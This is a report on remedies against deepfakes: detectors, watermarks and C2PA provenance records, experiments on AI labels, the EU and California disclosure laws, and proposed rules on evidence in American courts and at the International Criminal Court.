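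The results for the illustrated hints show how much the choice of remedy depends on the share of images that are fake. The table compares the hints with a hypothetical lesson that raises acceptance of real images by two percentage points and does not affect belief in fakes. For each, it gives the change in correct judgements per 1,000 images.

| Remedy | 1% fakes | 5% fakes | 20% fakes | 50% fakes |
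|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustrated hints, first experiment | −38 | −31 | −6 | +45 |
| Illustrated hints, repeat | −1 | +4 | +23 | +62 |
| Imaginary lesson on real images | +20 | +19 | +16 | +10 |

If 5% of images are fake, the imaginary lesson is better than the hints on either set of results, but if half are fake, the hints are much better. The two rows for the hints differ mainly because the loss for real images is uncertain, so measuring that loss more precisely matters as much as counting fakes.

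Neither number is known with much certainty. Acerbi and colleagues cite estimates that misinformation makes up between 0.7% and 6% of the news Americans consume online. But these estimates count news from unreliable sources and leave out personal posts, group chats and memes, which may be the source of many of the fakes people see. They also predate today's image and video generators. Farid's rough estimate that half of widely viewed online content is fake would favour the hints.

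Like the earlier break-even calculation, the table treats all mistakes as equally harmful. The best case for accepting some lost belief in true items is that believing a fake may do more harm than doubting something real. Tay, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2023), in *A focus shift in the evaluation of misinformation interventions*, point to the harm that misinformation can do to individuals and societies, for example by affecting health behaviour. Modirrousta-Galian and colleagues describe how false claims that the attacker was a Muslim asylum seeker fuelled riots after three girls were killed in Southport, England, in July 2024. If believing a fake is more than about six times as harmful as doubting a real image, the illustrated hints do more good than harm when 5% of images are fake, even on the results of the first experiment.

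Acerbi and colleagues answer that a true report could counter each false one, so believing the true report would do as much good as believing the false one would do harm. Their argument is weaker when the true report arrives after a riot has started. But doubting a true report can also do more harm than believing a false one, as it did when people dismissed the news from Poland in 1942.

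## Tests of remedies: labels, provenance and rules of evidence

Trained viewers still have to judge a picture by looking at it, which gets harder as generators improve. Other remedies give people information about where a file came from, or set rules about who must prove what when someone calls the file fake.

### Detectors, watermarks and signed records

A detector is software that examines a finished file for traces of AI generation and estimates whether it is synthetic. Anyone can run one on an anonymous clip, because it needs no cooperation from the clip's maker. But it can raise too many false alarms when most clips are genuine. For example, a detector might catch 90 per cent of fakes and wrongly flag 5 per cent of genuine files. If 950 of 1,000 clips are genuine, it would flag 45 fakes and about 48 genuine clips, so a flagged clip would be slightly more likely to be real than fake.

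A watermark is a signal that a company adds to the output of its image, video or audio generator. It may be a visible logo or a pattern in the pixels that only software can detect. A watermark is good evidence that a generator produced at least part of the file, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the file is genuine, since a forger can choose a generator that doesn't add them.

Both genuine and synthetic files can carry signed provenance records. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which draws on earlier projects by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. Its record, called a manifest, lists statements about a file's origin, edits and any use of AI. The camera or program that writes the manifest signs it with a secret key. Software can then check that the manifest belongs to the file and that nobody has changed it.

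| Tool | Who must cooperate | What a positive result supports | What no result means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Nobody | The file may be synthetic | The file may be genuine, or the detector missed the fake |
| Watermark | The company that runs the generator | A generator made at least part of the file | Very little |
| Signed record | The maker of the camera or software, and every site that passes the file on | The file has the recorded history, if the signer is honest | Very little while most genuine files have no record |

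### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a press photographer takes a picture of the mayor accepting an envelope. The photographer's camera attaches a signed manifest when it saves the picture. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to do this. The photographer then crops the picture in a program that supports the standard, and the program records the crop and signs the new version. A picture editor at the newspaper can check that the chain of signatures is unbroken.

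The record may disappear as soon as the picture leaves the newsroom. If the newspaper's website saves a smaller copy with software that does not support the standard, the copy has no manifest. A screenshot is a new file without one, and many messaging apps strip the manifest too. Darapaneni and colleagues write that most ways of uploading a file remove the record.

Some platforms do read these records. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, name Facebook, TikTok and LinkedIn among those that have adopted the standard to identify AI-generated material. YouTube also uses it to label genuine footage "Captured with a camera" when the record supports that label.

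A watermark can also help recover a lost manifest by leading software to a stored copy. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) counts this among the most reliable methods, along with checking a manifest that is still attached. It also warns that devices which sign files offline may be less secure, and that the coalition has not decided how to show such differences to the public. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) points out that someone may revoke the signing key after a picture is published. A reader who checks the picture a year later may then get a different result than the editor did.

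Even a perfect record does not prove that the mayor took a bribe. The envelope might contain a birthday card, or actors might have staged the scene. A camera that signs its photographs would also sign a photograph of a fake displayed on a high-quality screen. *Seeing Is No Longer Believing* (2026) argues more generally that valid credentials can document how someone produced a file but do not verify that the event happened.

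Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) conducted what they describe as the first comprehensive independent security analysis of the standard, *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*. They concluded that the current specifications do not achieve their own security goals, and that nobody should yet rely on them for journalism or legal evidence. Editors can still use a manifest as one clue among several, but they would be unwise to publish a disputed picture based on the manifest alone.

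A missing provenance record is stronger evidence that a picture is fake when more genuine pictures reach viewers with their records intact. In the model of the mayor's clip with f at 0.30, there are 300 genuine clips and 150 fakes. Assuming that forgers cannot obtain a valid signature, if a tenth of the genuine clips keep their records, 270 of the 420 unsigned clips are genuine. Belief in an unsigned clip should then be 64 per cent, only slightly below the 67 per cent it would be if no clips were signed. If nine-tenths of the genuine clips keep their records, only 30 of the 180 unsigned clips are genuine, and belief should be 17 per cent.

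Darapaneni and colleagues call a manifest "silent when absent", meaning that a missing manifest is not evidence either way about whether a picture is genuine. That is roughly right while few genuine pictures carry one, but if the standard were widely adopted, a missing manifest would be a reason to doubt a picture.

### What labels do to belief

Most readers will never inspect a manifest and will see only a short label, such as "AI-generated". Several experiments have tested how such labels affect belief in true items.

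Altay and Gilardi (2024) put AI labels on news headlines. According to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, people trusted the labelled headlines slightly less, even when the headlines were true or written by a person, because they assumed that AI had written the whole text. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) tested a labelled article on a probability sample of British adults, which represents the population better than the volunteers in most such studies. The label made the article seem less accurate but had limited other effects.

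Höltervennhoff and colleagues ran the most informative experiment on pictures, with 1,354 people in the United States and the European Union. Each person judged whether the claims in 24 social media posts were true. Half the posts had AI-generated pictures and half had human-made ones, and half the claims in each set were true. One group saw no labels, another saw correct labels on all the AI-generated pictures, and the last group saw labels that were wrong for a third of the posts. The table compares the two groups that saw labels with the group that saw none.

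| Claim | Picture | Correct judgements when labels were in use |
|---|---|---|
| False | AI-generated | More |
| True | AI-generated | Fewer |
| False | Human-made | Fewer |
| True | Human-made | No measurable change |

The test in the last row matters most for genuine evidence. Labelling AI-generated pictures did not make people doubt true claims with real pictures, but it did make them believe more of the false claims that came with real photographs, such as photographs taken out of context. Participants seem to have treated a label as a sign that the claim was false and the lack of one as a sign that it was true.

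Labels slightly improved people's recognition of false claims with AI-generated pictures, as intended, from 82.1% to 84.9%. But overall, people were slightly worse at telling true claims from false ones with labels (d′ of 0.41, compared with 0.47 without), a difference that was only just statistically significant. All the groups leaned towards calling claims false, and labels did not change this bias.

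The researchers could not find enough real examples of true claims illustrated with AI-generated pictures, so they made their own by changing the captions of false posts. News organisations rarely illustrate true stories with realistic AI-generated pictures, so this loss of belief may seldom occur at present. It could matter more to human rights groups that alter pictures to hide witnesses' faces. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes a study in which readers responded better to generated news images when the stated reason for using them was privacy rather than saving money. Generated images still lowered trust in the organisation compared with photographs.

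Wrong labels on genuine photographs might do more damage. People who saw some wrong labels did not judge true claims with human-made pictures significantly differently from people who saw correct labels. But each person in the group with wrong labels saw only two such pictures labelled wrongly, too few to rule out an effect. Mistaken accusations did make genuine material less credible in the experiments by Freeze and colleagues and by Hameleers and Marquart.

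Even among participants who had seen only correct labels, 48.9% said afterwards that they had the impression some human-made pictures were wrongly labelled. The question may have prompted this answer, but most participants also expected users to lose trust in a labelling system once they noticed its mistakes.

The extra belief in unlabelled false claims resembles what Pennycook and colleagues called the implied truth effect in 2020. They found that when fact-checkers' warnings appear on some items, people trust the items without warnings more, apparently because they assume those items have passed a check. Altay and Gilardi looked for a similar effect of AI labels on headlines and did not find one, so pictures may differ from text, or the effect may depend on what people think the labels are for.

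If people do draw conclusions from missing labels, viewers who often see "Captured with a camera" on genuine pictures might begin to suspect footage without those words. None of these experiments tested that, because none put provenance marks on some genuine photographs and left them off others. Höltervennhoff and colleagues cite a study of marks similar to C2PA's, in which participants confused the credibility of the mark with the credibility of the picture. This suggests that viewers could doubt a genuine picture because its record is incomplete or broken, but a direct test would have to measure belief in the unmarked pictures.

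The wording of a label also matters. *Unspectacular Feed* contrasts labels that describe how an item was made with labels that warn it may mislead. Both kinds reduced belief in misleading posts, but the warnings did more to discourage sharing. A platform can reserve warnings for misleading items, whereas an "AI-generated" label also applies to accurate ones. But the experiment used only misleading AI-generated pictures, according to Höltervennhoff and colleagues, so it could not show how either kind of label affects belief in true pictures.

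### Disclosure laws in Europe and California

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has required some of this labelling since 2 August 2026, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Companies that provide generative AI must mark its output in a form that software can read, according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*. People and organisations that use AI to create deepfakes, or text on matters of public interest, must disclose that the material is artificial. Usercentrics, which sells compliance software, notes an exemption where a person reviews the material before publication and has editorial control.

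Generators on the market before 2 August had until 2 December 2026 to begin marking their output. This extension did not cover the duty to disclose deepfakes, according to Net Influencer's *The EU AI Act and the Creator Economy*. Material that was circulating before August does not have to be marked, though the European Commission recommends marking it where feasible, according to the law firm Cobalt.

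The Commission published guidelines on these duties on 20 July 2026, alongside a voluntary code of practice on marking AI-generated content. The Commission and the EU's AI Board have accepted the code as an adequate way for companies to comply.

These duties will produce more labels on synthetic media, but they do little to show that a genuine recording is genuine. A forger has no reason to comply. If readers take an unlabelled picture to be real, as participants in Höltervennhoff and colleagues' study tended to, the law could make unlabelled fakes more convincing.

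California's AI Transparency Act also covers genuine recordings. From 2 August 2026, a date set by a 2025 amendment, large AI providers must embed hidden disclosures in AI-generated images, video and audio, and offer a free tool for checking whether their own system made a file. From 1 January 2027, the amended act requires large online platforms to tell users about provenance data attached to a file, and forbids them from knowingly removing it where keeping it is technically feasible. From 2028, makers of cameras and phones must give buyers of new devices the option of embedding such data in what they record.

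The duty on platforms addresses the point where the mayor's photograph lost its record. The duty on device makers would give many more people devices that can sign pictures, but only as they replace their phones. In the meantime, the share of genuine pictures with a record would rise, so under the probability model unsigned pictures would deserve less belief.

### What someone who alleges a deepfake must show in an American court

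Courts have to decide whether a jury may see a recording before anyone knows for certain that it is genuine. In American federal courts, under Rule 901, the side offering a video usually needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that side says it is. A witness who knows the scene can often provide this evidence. The other side can still argue to the jury that the video is fake.

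The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), a group mainly of judges and lawyers that drafts changes to the federal rules, has written a possible addition for deepfakes, Rule 901(c). Under it, the party alleging a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that someone fabricated the item with generative AI. Only then would the party offering the item have to convince the judge that it was more likely than not authentic. Anyone planning to allege a deepfake would normally have to give notice before trial.

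A bare claim that a recording might be fake would fail at the first step, as would a general argument like Tesla's that its chief executive is a frequent target of deepfakes. Without that step, the committee reasons, a broad claim could force the other side to spend time and money authenticating every video. The standard is higher at the second step because anyone can now easily make a convincing fake.

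The committee also discusses the liar's dividend in its draft note, arguing that judges can already prevent jurors from coming to think no evidence can be trusted. In *United States v. Peterson* (2019), an appeals court upheld a judge's refusal to let a defendant demonstrate how easy it is to fake a text message, because nothing connected the demonstration to the messages in the case. In *Lee v. City of Troy*, a court overturned a judgment for the defendant after a defence lawyer told jurors, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured". Such rulings give jurors some protection from the kind of general warning that made viewers doubt the genuine clip of Mitt Romney.

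Rule 901(c) is still a draft. In May 2026 the committee decided that an amendment was not warranted for now, because courts had seen few disputes over alleged deepfakes. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026) reports that 15 of 931 judges surveyed had faced a claim that evidence was a deepfake. According to LCJ's *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, the committee meant to keep the text ready, and a symposium planned for October 2026 was to consider whether it was needed. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the wider project.

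That project includes a draft Rule 707 on the output of AI systems. It would require a party who offers such output without an expert witness to show that the system is reliable, which would normally take an expert anyway. The rule would presumably apply to a detector's score offered to a jury. The committee has put this draft on hold too.

Judges seem to be reaching a similar position without a new rule. internetcases (2026) reported in October that the Iowa Supreme Court had held that merely suggesting a video could be a deepfake is not enough to keep it out of evidence. Esquire Solutions' *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges* reports that some surveyed federal judges would want a challenger to point to a visible flaw in the video, while others mentioned an outside fact, such as proof that the person shown had never been to the location.

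The legal scholar Riana Pfefferkorn argues against raising the standard for authenticating evidence. According to Starling Lab's (2026) summary of her view, few deepfakes have reached federal courts, so it is unclear what a higher standard would prevent at present. She thinks judges can instead be stricter about witnesses, for example by accepting a video on a witness's word only if that witness was at the scene. Lawyers can also challenge a file's history under the existing rules.

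The small number of disputes suggests that false denials are rare in court, since any made there would be counted. It is weaker evidence about successful forgeries, because a fake that nobody questions never becomes a dispute. Forged video has reached at least one courtroom. According to a 2026 appeals court opinion published by FindLaw, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a California case decided in September 2025, was apparently one of the first in which a trial judge had to deal with it.

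### Synthetic doubt at the International Criminal Court

The International Criminal Court tries people for war crimes and other mass atrocities, often using footage from phones and social media. None of its chambers has yet ruled on a fully developed claim that such evidence is AI-generated. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof*, by Seyed Mohammad Sadegh Dashti of the University of Tehran, proposes how they should rule on such claims.

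Under Dashti's procedure, the side offering a recording would first explain where the file came from, how investigators collected and stored it, and whether anyone used AI to enhance it. A recording central to the case would need a fuller account than a background picture. The side that objects would then have to give a concrete reason for suspicion. A missing original, inconsistent dates in the file's data or a detector alert about a particular face could be enough, but the general claim that videos can be deepfaked would not be. If the objecting side gave such a reason, the judges would respond in proportion to it, for example by ordering the release of collection records, hearing an expert, giving the recording less weight or, exceptionally, excluding it.

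The obvious objection is that this makes accused people prove something. Under the Rome Statute, the court's founding treaty, the accused must not bear any reversal of the burden of proof or "any onus of rebuttal". Dashti answers that the accused would only have to give a reason to examine the recording more closely, not prove that it is fake, and that the prosecution would still have to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt. He compares this requirement to the existing rule that the defence must give notice of an alibi.

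Dashti sets a lower threshold than the American draft, which requires enough evidence to support a finding of fabrication. The difference matters when one side holds all the files, because a defendant who has seen only a compressed copy may be unable to show signs of forgery that would be visible in the original. Dashti would have the judges consider ordering disclosure before dismissing the defendant's objection as too vague.

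He applies the procedure to the 2017 arrest warrant for Mahmoud Al-Werfalli, a Libyan commander, which relied on social media videos of alleged executions. If the case had gone to trial under this procedure, the defence could not have discredited the videos just by saying that execution footage can be faked. Prosecutors would have had to explain how they obtained the videos and what else supported them, such as evidence of where and when they were filmed. The lack of a C2PA record on footage from 2017 would have counted neither for nor against it.

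### People who film abuses without secure equipment

Dashti treats a missing record as ordinarily neutral, which agrees with the probability model for most war footage. The relevant comparison is with genuine recordings by people in the same position, not with press photographs. If hardly anyone in a besieged town owns a phone that signs its files, a missing signature is almost no evidence of whether a video from that town is genuine, even if nine-tenths of newspaper pictures are signed. A distant viewer who is used to seeing provenance marks may not take this into account.

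The other tools also work worst for these witnesses. Their footage is often noisy and low in resolution, and a witness may have sent it through several apps before anyone preserved it. Each transfer can remove data an expert would need, and compression can cause a detector to label genuine footage as fake. A signed record that includes the time, place and device could also help the people responsible for an abuse identify whoever filmed it.

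The draft American rule could also weaken the testimony of people who record events themselves. The committee's note says that once an opponent has presented some evidence of fabrication, the word of a witness with knowledge will not ordinarily be enough to show that a recording is authentic. The reason given is that such a witness may honestly mistake a deepfake for the real thing. This makes sense for a relative who recognises a voice on a recording, but much less for the person who made it. A judge could still believe that person, but the opponent could cite the note to argue that more evidence is needed.

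Proper forensic work is likely to be expensive because it may require the original file, the phone, records from a platform and an expert's time. Prosecutors can often pay for this, but local journalists and victims' groups may not be able to. A powerful defendant who raises a plausible technical objection can therefore impose costs on them even if the objection eventually fails.

Investigators can reduce the burden by saving the original file early and computing its hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. A matching hash shows that nobody has changed the file since they collected it, but it could already have been fake. The best evidence that it was genuine when collected usually comes from outside the recording, such as satellite images, weather records, other witnesses or a second video from a different angle. None of these methods depends on what phone the person filmed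 with.

Lower standards for this footage would create a different injustice, because some accused people cannot afford experts either and could be convicted on a forged video of an atrocity. Dashti's proposal addresses this by matching what each side must show to what it could reasonably have obtained. It gives judges wide discretion, and no court has yet tested whether they would use it consistently.
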